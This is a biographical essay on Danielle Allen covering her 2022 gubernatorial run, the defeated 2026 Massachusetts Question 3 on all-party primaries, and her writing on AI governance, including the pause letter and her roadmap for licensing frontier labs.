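Allen, a Democrat who had never run for office, entered the race for governor in June 2021 after exploring a run for six months. She promised to invest in what she called "the building blocks of social infrastructure", which WBUR (2021) reported as housing, transportation, schools and justice. She also proposed decriminalizing possession of small amounts of any drug. She said she was the first Black woman to run for statewide office in Massachusetts.

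She withdrew on February 15, 2022, a few weeks after the attorney general, Maura Healey, joined the race. Massachusetts Democrats choose convention delegates at local caucuses, and a candidate needs votes from 15 percent of them to appear on the primary ballot. "We did our math and there was no path," she said in GBH's *It's just pure math* (2022). In her withdrawal statement, she blamed the caucus system for keeping "non-traditional candidates" off the ballot.

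The rule probably would have kept her off the ballot, but she also had little support among voters. CommonWealth Beacon's *Danielle Allen ends gubernatorial campaign* cites a poll of likely Democratic primary voters in which she had 3 percent, against 48 percent for Healey and 12 percent for the state senator Sonia Chang-Diaz. More than three-quarters of those polled had never heard of Allen, although she had raised $1.3 million. An easier route to the ballot would have given her more time to become known, but she was far behind.

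Allen said she would make ballot access a priority. She now chairs Partners In Democracy, which advocates for democratic reform, and FairVote, a national organization best known for promoting ranked-choice voting.

### Question 3

In November 2026, Massachusetts voted on whether to abolish party primaries for state elections, the largest test of Allen's reform work. She had backed the idea since 2023 and formed the Coalition for Healthy Democracy to promote it. In *For Accountability and Competitive Elections, Vote ‘Yes’ on Question 3* (Allen, 2026), which the Crimson published on election day, she wrote that she had borrowed $50,000 from her retirement account to make the first donation. She added $30,000 left over from her candidate committee. The campaign gathered more than 100,000 signatures, from all but three of the state's 351 municipalities.

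Each party now holds its own primary, and voters who belong to no party, about two-thirds of the total, can choose either ballot. Question 3 would have created an all-party primary, in which voters picked one candidate for each office from a single ballot listing every candidate. The top two would have advanced to the November election, even if both belonged to the same party. Candidates for governor and lieutenant governor would have had to run as a pair from the primary onward.

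Allen argued that a top-two system would move the real contest to November, when more people vote. In a state where the Democratic nominee almost always wins, the Democratic primary usually decides the result, but only about 20 percent of people vote in primaries, compared with 50 to 70 percent in November. She wrote that politicians without rivals do not have to listen, and she recalled a meeting in Springfield where well-informed residents told her they did not plan to vote because there were "no choices on the ballot".

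Among opponents, Duquette and Friedman (2026) argued in *All-party primaries would be a step backwards for Massachusetts* that parties could no longer control who used their labels, which would break the link between officeholders and party platforms. Julian Cyr, a state senator, said his first win, with a grassroots campaign, would have been much harder if he had effectively had to fight the primary twice. Others warned that insurgent candidates for governor would struggle to recruit a running mate early, before they looked likely to win.

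The two sides also argued about "lockouts", partly because they used the word differently. Allen counted only elections in which the minority party takes both places on the November ballot because the majority party's vote is split among more candidates. For example, if five Democrats evenly split 60 percent of the primary vote and two Republicans evenly split the other 40, each Democrat gets 12 percent and each Republican 20, so both Republicans advance. She found three such cases in more than 2,300 elections in California and Washington. Jonathan Cohn of Progressive Massachusetts used the word for any November election that leaves out a major party. In Massachusetts that would often mean a race between two Democrats, which Allen considered better than one Democrat with no serious opponent.

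The evidence from other states was mixed. Allen wrote that contested elections rose sharply in every state that adopted such a system, though she linked to her own campaign's website for the figures. The legislature's Special Joint Committee on Initiative Petitions (2026), which recommended taking no action on the petition, cited a California study that found turnout rose in the primary but fell in the general election, the one Allen wanted to make decisive. The committee also noted that neither California's nor Washington's legislature has any independent or third-party members. The committee's members were judging the rules of their own elections, but that does not make the turnout finding wrong.

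Opponents even cited a report from FairVote, which Allen chairs. It found that three-quarters of Washington's preliminary races were uncontested in the first three cycles after the change, according to the summary in *Ballot Question 3 Seeks to End Single-Party Primaries* (Ruiz-Macias and Saneyoshi, 2026). This damages her case if "uncontested" means that only one candidate ran, because the reform had then not produced the rivals she promised. It damages her case less if the term includes primaries with two candidates, who would both have advanced to compete in November.

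Her coalition spent more than $4.63 million, and the two committees opposing it spent more than $50,000. Many of the six-figure donations came from people tied to private equity, and opponents objected to that. Allen replied that some of the same donors had supported ranked-choice voting in 2020 and that her current critics had not complained then. The 2020 measure had lost as well. It had 45.5 percent of the vote with 80 percent of precincts reporting (Dorchester Reporter, 2020), although its supporters had raised nearly $10 million and its opponents about $3,500.

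Question 3 did worse. It led by 51 percent to 32 in an August poll reported by IVN, a news site that covers election reform, and by five and ten points in two polls in late October. On November 3, 61 percent of voters rejected it, according to *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026).

### Her theory after the defeat

Organization may have decided the result, though money did not. Former governors Deval Patrick, a Democrat, and Charlie Baker, a Republican, supported Question 3. Both state parties, labor unions and progressive groups opposed it, an alliance that *Odd bedfellows* (Lisinski, 2026) described in August. Undecided voters often look to people they trust when a measure is complicated, and most of those people opposed this one. That explanation fits the late swing, though no survey has confirmed it.

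On the same day that Massachusetts voters rejected a change to how they choose candidates, they approved two measures that gave them easier access to the existing system. Same-day voter registration passed with more than 56 percent of the vote, and a measure opening the legislature's and governor's records to the public passed with more than 86 percent. Allen had given money to the public records campaign too.

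The theory in Allen's *Justice by Means of Democracy* does not require a top-two primary, so a person could accept all of it and still have voted against Question 3. Many opponents of the measure shared her aim of political equality. They thought parties help people without money to pool their influence, and that the new system would favor candidates who could afford two large campaigns. Cohn conceded that the current system was not good but thought the alternative was worse.

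The defeat leaves untested her main prediction, that more competition in November would bring discouraged residents of Springfield, Massachusetts, back to the polls. It is more of a problem for her account of how reform happens. Her commission reached unanimity because members could accept a package of thirty-one proposals despite their doubts about some of them. With a ballot question, people who distrust the system have to approve each reform on its own. The argument of *Our Declaration* implies that they are also the right people to judge it.

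## Her work on technology and artificial intelligence

Allen was writing about digital technology well before generative AI arrived. She and the historian of technology Jennifer Light edited *From Voice to Influence* (2015), a collection about how citizens can turn what they say online into political power. She now works on the subject mainly through GETTING-Plurality, the Allen Lab's research network on governing new technologies. Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, co-directs the network. Allen wrote her main AI papers with co-authors, so they show what she was willing to sign, but not necessarily what she would have written alone.

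### The case against a single general intelligence

In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the leading AI companies had the wrong goal. Allen was one of its seven authors, along with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. They objected to the plan to build autonomous machines that would match people at everything and then surpass them, but not to neural networks as such. OpenAI, for example, refers in its mission statement to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

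Part of their case is economic. A machine that is much worse than a person at a task does not threaten anyone's job, and they thought a much better one would seldom be a direct substitute either. The damage comes near human level, where an employer can replace a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. The worker loses a wage and the economy gains little, so human parity is the least productive target for research. They preferred projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which did something computers already did better than people and so gave medical researchers something new to work with.

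The claim about much better machines is doubtful. The paper notes that calculating machines replaced the poorly paid people who had done arithmetic by hand. Its main statistic, that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the recent rise in wage inequality, also comes from an era of industrial robotics, as the authors acknowledge. The statistic is evidence of how labor-replacing machines can affect wages, but it does not measure the effect of language models.

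They also thought it was a mistake to describe intelligence as autonomous. People solve hard problems through language, institutions and stored knowledge, and early humans improved their tools very slowly when they lacked ways to share and remember what they learned. A machine that pursues a numerical goal by itself runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for when it is optimized too hard. Siddarth and colleagues wanted limited systems that stay embedded in human institutions. They doubted that work on AI ethics or safety could fix the problem while the field's goal stayed the same, and compared such work to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France.

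Their last objection was to concentrated control. They estimated that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the language model GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. By their estimate, this was roughly as much capital per person as Soviet central planners directed in 1975. The comparison is loose, because Microsoft's money went to OpenAI as a whole, but it explains why someone with Allen's views on domination would worry about AI even if it worked perfectly.

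As an alternative, they proposed "digital plurality", meaning many different technologies that help people think and decide together. Their examples included Wikipedia and Taiwan's online public consultations. They declined to name one correct path.

The paper's technical argument has aged worse than its political one. Companies kept concentrating investment in general models, which now do long and difficult tasks with little supervision. That is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomous intelligence is a confused goal. These abilities leave open the question of who should control such systems and make it more pressing.

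### The call for a pause

Allen signed an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the letter in March 2023. Two days later, Allen predicted in GBH's *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of artificial intelligence* (2023) that there would be layoffs in the technology industry.

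She gave her reasons, which concerned government more than the technology itself, in a Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready* (Allen, 2023). She wrote that a healthy democracy could regulate AI and put it to good use, but she doubted that America's was ready. In her view, reformers had only begun to repair the damage done by social media, and AI would now help people spread misinformation. She also wrote that AI would disrupt the work of lawyers and coders, in a passage reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *This advance will increase productivity but also supercharge dislocation* (2023).

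Allen asked for public investment in outside audits of AI models, faster work on technical standards and "compute governance" (regulation of the computing power that models need). She also hoped that a pause would give governments time to try the new tools themselves.

Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023) argued that people learn by trial and error, that AI would be no exception and that a pause would not work anyway. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called instead for a pause on dystopian thinking in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported that the linguist Emily Bender called the letter a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom makes AI companies look more powerful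 than they are, and that several people on the original list of signatories had not signed. Beth Noveck, now a fellow at the Allen Lab, opposed the moratorium because she wanted more effort to go into using AI for democracy.

Bender's complaint is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of the letter but less so of Allen's column, which was mostly about misinformation, jobs and weak institutions. The practical objection is harder for Allen to answer, because the labs did not pause and six months would have been very little time for the repairs she had in mind. Her own commission on democracy took about two years just to write its recommendations.

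### Collapse and singularity

Allen's next essay, *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024), set out the political dangers more systematically. It described two threats to democracy, which Allen and Weyl called collapse and singularity.

Collapse is the failure of the information that self-government depends on. Generative models let people deceive others, or circulate material stripped of its context, faster and on a larger scale than before. In Selcuk Gultasli's August 2026 interview *Prof. Allen*, for the European Center for Populism Studies, Allen said that collapse includes the breakdown of systems for proving identity, since voters and officials need to know who is speaking to them as well as whether a claim is true.

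Allen and Weyl used the word "singularity" for a concentration of power, rather than its usual meaning of a moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human control. Advanced models are so expensive, and the competition to build them so intense, that a few companies or governments could gain power that no electorate can check. Allen told Gultasli that this can happen through money, which buys political influence, or through control of data and the means of surveillance.

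Considering the two dangers together is useful because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For instance, a government could fight impersonation by making everyone use a single identity system, but whoever ran that system would gain a great deal of power. Officials who considered only misinformation might overlook that risk.

In October 2025, after the 2024 elections, the same journal published *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, an essay by other writers. By then the emphasis had moved to slower changes. The essay also warned of concentrated wealth and power. It said the threat to trustworthy information came from the economics of media and technology, which would continue even if deepfakes never decided an election.

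### A roadmap for governing AI

Allen's most detailed proposals are in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), which the Allen Lab released as a preprint in January 2024. The paper applied her power-sharing liberalism to AI. The six authors, who included Stanger and Sarah Hubbard, stated that they had all contributed equally. A seventh, Omoaholo Omoakhalen, joined for the journal version (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025).

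The argument starts from four propositions:

1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires individual autonomy, including a share in governing.
3. Autonomy requires the values of democratic governance.
4. Autonomy also requires a material basis, so the economy should give people a productive role in it as well as an income.

The fourth proposition explains why Allen is wary of answering automation with cash payments alone. Someone who lives comfortably on government payments may still have lost bargaining power and a place in the economy. Regulators usually ask whether an AI system invades privacy or discriminates. Based on the third proposition, Allen and her colleagues wanted them to ask also whether it weakens people's ability to govern themselves.

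They used bail decisions to show what officials miss when they look only at the software. If a court uses an algorithm to help decide which defendants to release before trial, and its developers trained it on records that reflect racial bias, its recommendations will reinforce that bias. They call this a capability risk, because the fault lies in what the system does. Judges may also defer to the algorithm more and more, until the public stops regarding the court as legitimate. They call this an interaction risk, because it comes from the way a system and an institution affect each other. Removing the racial bias would not remove this second risk, and a fairer, more accurate algorithm might even increase it, since judges would have better reason to defer.

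The paper then assigns governments six tasks:

- **Mitigating harm.** Existing agencies enforce consumer, labor and anti-discrimination law against AI products, and a coordinating body helps them share what they learn. They also watch for harm to whole systems, such as the courts.
- **Mastering new capabilities.** A regulator licenses the labs whose models it expects to do new things, and sets conditions for releasing them.
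- **Blocking bad actors.** Governments support security testing and tools that identify synthetic media, and cooperate across borders against fraud and cyberattacks.
- **Steering toward public goods.** Public research money goes to uses that markets may neglect, such as personalized education.
- **Building human capital.** Universities encourage technical graduates to spend part of their careers in public service, and every agency's AI staff includes people with training in ethics.
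- **Strengthening democratic steering.** States adopt ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries, and governments build digital tools for public participation.

The last task reflects Allen's wider campaign for electoral reform, and the evidence for it is thin. The authors suggest that these reforms might discourage negative campaigning and so limit the damage from AI-generated attacks. They ask political scientists to keep studying the reforms, but by the end of the section they recommend adopting them.

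#### Licenses and public computers

The licensing proposal went further than federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies with enough computing power report to the Commerce Department, but did not give the department authority to license them. Allen and colleagues wanted licensed labs to meet standards for security and continuous testing, before and after release.

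A regulator that depends on a lab's own computers and test results cannot check the lab independently. So they proposed that the Energy Department invest in public computing capacity and that the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security be able to evaluate models themselves. They wrote that this would need significant public funding but gave no figure.

The license requirement would apply to research on models that someone expects to have new capabilities. This is a problem because the capabilities that most worried the authors are "emergent", meaning that they may appear without anyone having planned them. A threshold based on computing power is cruder, but officials can measure it in advance.

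Licensing could also favor the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and compliance staff. That would be hard to reconcile with the attack on centralized control in *How AI Fails Us*. The roadmap supports anti-monopoly enforcement, but it also calls for a global agreement against the unregulated release of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It cites a statement from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that openness makes AI safer. It does not resolve the practical conflict between collapse and singularity, which is how to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them without leaving AI to a few companies.

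#### Present harms and existential risk

Allen and colleagues reject as a "false dichotomy" the view, common among writers on AI policy, that present harms such as biased software compete for attention with the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They blame the way governments divide up the work. Existing agencies can deal with harms similar to those they already regulate, while a new agency or task force watches for emergent capabilities. Officials could then act without first settling a philosophical dispute.

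This is right about much of the dispute, since a civil rights office can investigate biased hiring software while nuclear specialists test whether a model helps people build weapons. But better organization does not create more money, expert staff or time in Congress. Some policies also help with one problem and worsen the other. For example, limits on open models may keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but they also make it harder for outside researchers to look for bias.

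#### Funders, critics and the executive order

The research began in GETTING-Plurality, with support from the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it had an interest in how the government would regulate frontier labs. The paper discloses the funding, and its proposals for licenses, independent audits and antitrust enforcement are not obviously what a sponsor would want. The funding is still relevant when considering how a license might protect established firms.

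Allen presented the paper at a network workshop, where Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of technology, was the commentator. The Ash Center's *A Roadmap for Governing AI* records the session. The proposals suffered a setback when Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. The roadmap had used the order as its main American example, both for the Commerce Department's role and for councils to coordinate the agencies.

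Allen and her co-authors had said that their approach could work in other countries, and its principles do not depend on Biden's order. In the United States, however, their plan relied heavily on federal agencies and lost much of its basis when the next president cancelled the order. They had complained that the order overlooked threats to democratic stability. It was also a poor example of durable democratic control, because a president could cancel it alone.

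Other members of the lab have continued to advise the government under their own names. In *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*, Hubbard and Stanger answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. The submission's page does not name Allen, and her directorship of the lab and place in the network do not make it a statement of her views.

### DOGE and the argument with Curtis Yarvin

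In February 2025 Allen spoke at an AI conference in Paris about the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project under Elon Musk. Both their names had appeared on the pause letter two years earlier. According to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she described DOGE as an extreme ideology being put into practice. In her account, neoreactionaries divide people into the talented and the untalented, measure talent by success in technology and business, and want to replace constitutional democracies with corporate states. Someone who believed this would see no reason to preserve institutions that restrain the talented.

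Allen contrasted that ideology with "synthetic technocracy", which leaves corporations in control of technology and compensates everyone else with policies such as a universal basic income. She objected that people need power and productive work as well as a safety net. She preferred plurality, which in government would mean using AI to make agencies more responsive and more efficient. She later made a similar case with Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy, in Harvard Kennedy School's *AI can make governing better instead of worse*. They warned that careless use could create security holes and automate bad decisions, and wanted officials to use AI alongside their own judgment.

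Her categories help show who would hold power under each vision, but they are too general. She treated effective altruism as another name for synthetic technocracy, although that movement is about using evidence to do the most good and has no agreed plan for corporate control or a basic income. Her explanation of DOGE also requires evidence about what the people running it believed, because ordinary hostility to federal spending could have produced many of the same cuts.

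On May 5, 2025, Allen debated Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer turned blogger who is one of neoreaction's best-known writers and wants to replace American democracy with a monarchy. Yarvin's publisher organized the event at the Harvard Faculty Club with help from a conservative student group, and Allen agreed to take part because students asked her. She told Harvard Magazine (*Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin*, 2025) that she would not have invited Yarvin to an academic forum of her own, because his work was too full of historical errors and bad arguments.

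The debate was about democracy rather than AI, and its first motion was that concentrated executive authority secures a society's stability and flourishing better than democratic institutions do. Yarvin said that America was hardly a democracy, since 98 percent of House incumbents win reelection, and dismissed Allen's book as the work of a believer. Allen agreed that incumbency was a serious problem but said it was an engineering problem that reformers could fix without giving anyone absolute power. She also said that being a "narcissistic nihilist" was not her "jam", according to The New York Times' *At Harvard, a clash between democracy and monarchy* (2025).

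She made a more careful argument the next day in The Wall Street Journal. Allen (2025) granted that Yarvin was right about failing institutions and about experts who could not see their own part in the failure. She wrote that his mistake was to begin from human differences. She argued that people can compare themselves with one another only because they are all human, and that all humans share a capacity for moral judgment and a drive to make tomorrow better than today. A government should therefore, in her view, protect people's freedom to direct their own lives.

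Some students thought the two speakers had talked past each other. One graduate student told Harvard Magazine that he had hoped to hear why individual rights produce good results, and that Allen had not explained it. This was a real gap in her argument. She said that autocracies have consistently violated freedom, which settles the question for anyone who already agrees that a government may not trade freedom for prosperity, but listeners who wanted to know which system delivers more stability needed a comparison of how countries have fared. Aidan Fitzsimons, a student in Allen's seminar, noticed that Yarvin also left a gap, criticizing Covid research and Harvard but never explaining what was good about monarchy.

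### Democratic reform before AI regulation

The roadmap had proposed AI regulation and electoral reform together, but by August 2026 Allen put electoral reform first. When Gultasli asked which reforms would let governments regulate AI on constitutional principles, she said that the question of specific rules was "operating at the wrong level". She argued that the United States first had to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because otherwise power would stay with people "in bed with the tech companies", however well drafted the rules were.

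Allen called for a formal "bill of rights against the powers of AI", like those earlier generations wrote as nation-states gained power. The existing rights to free expression, association and protection from unreasonable searches would still apply, but legal scholars would need to spell out what they require under AI surveillance. She named the European Union's data protection law as a good model. She also wanted renewed trust-busting, like the campaigns against industrial monopolies in the early twentieth century, and thought Europe should build up its own technology companies to challenge American ones.

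Her comparison with Europe supports part of the argument. If Europe can regulate these companies, liberal democracy is not inherently too weak to do it, and the obstacle in America is political. But European politicians also have less to lose by restraining the companies, because most of them are American.

The larger difficulty is how long democratic reform takes. Three months after the interview, Massachusetts voters rejected the all-party primary that Allen had spent years promoting. If regulation has to wait for such reforms, companies could become more entrenched and better able to block the reforms. Allen's own history of trust-busting suggests that regulation can come first, since governments broke up the great monopolies while many Americans, including most Black citizens in the South, still could not vote freely.

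She also revised her 2022 account of how social media had shrunk distances. She now expected people to lose trust in what they see online and rely instead on people they know, so that the world would "become much bigger again". If so, distrust may restore some of the protection that James Madison expected from distance, but it would also make it harder for a large country to agree on facts.

Allen told Gultasli she wished she could give a list of the changes democracies need. She thought evaluators of new AI models should ask whether a technology strengthens or weakens human judgment, and called this the hard question. Bail decisions would be a good place to start testing this. A court system could randomly choose some judges to receive an algorithm's scores while others worked without them. Researchers could then track how often judges overruled a bad score, and whether their unaided decisions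 got worse over time. When licensing models, a regulator could record what its examiners expected each one to do and later compare that with what users discovered.

Until someone runs such tests, officials can use Allen's policy papers to identify harms that no agency monitors and values that a narrow risk assessment leaves out. The papers provide much weaker grounds for choosing a license over a reporting rule, or a new agency over more staff for an existing one.
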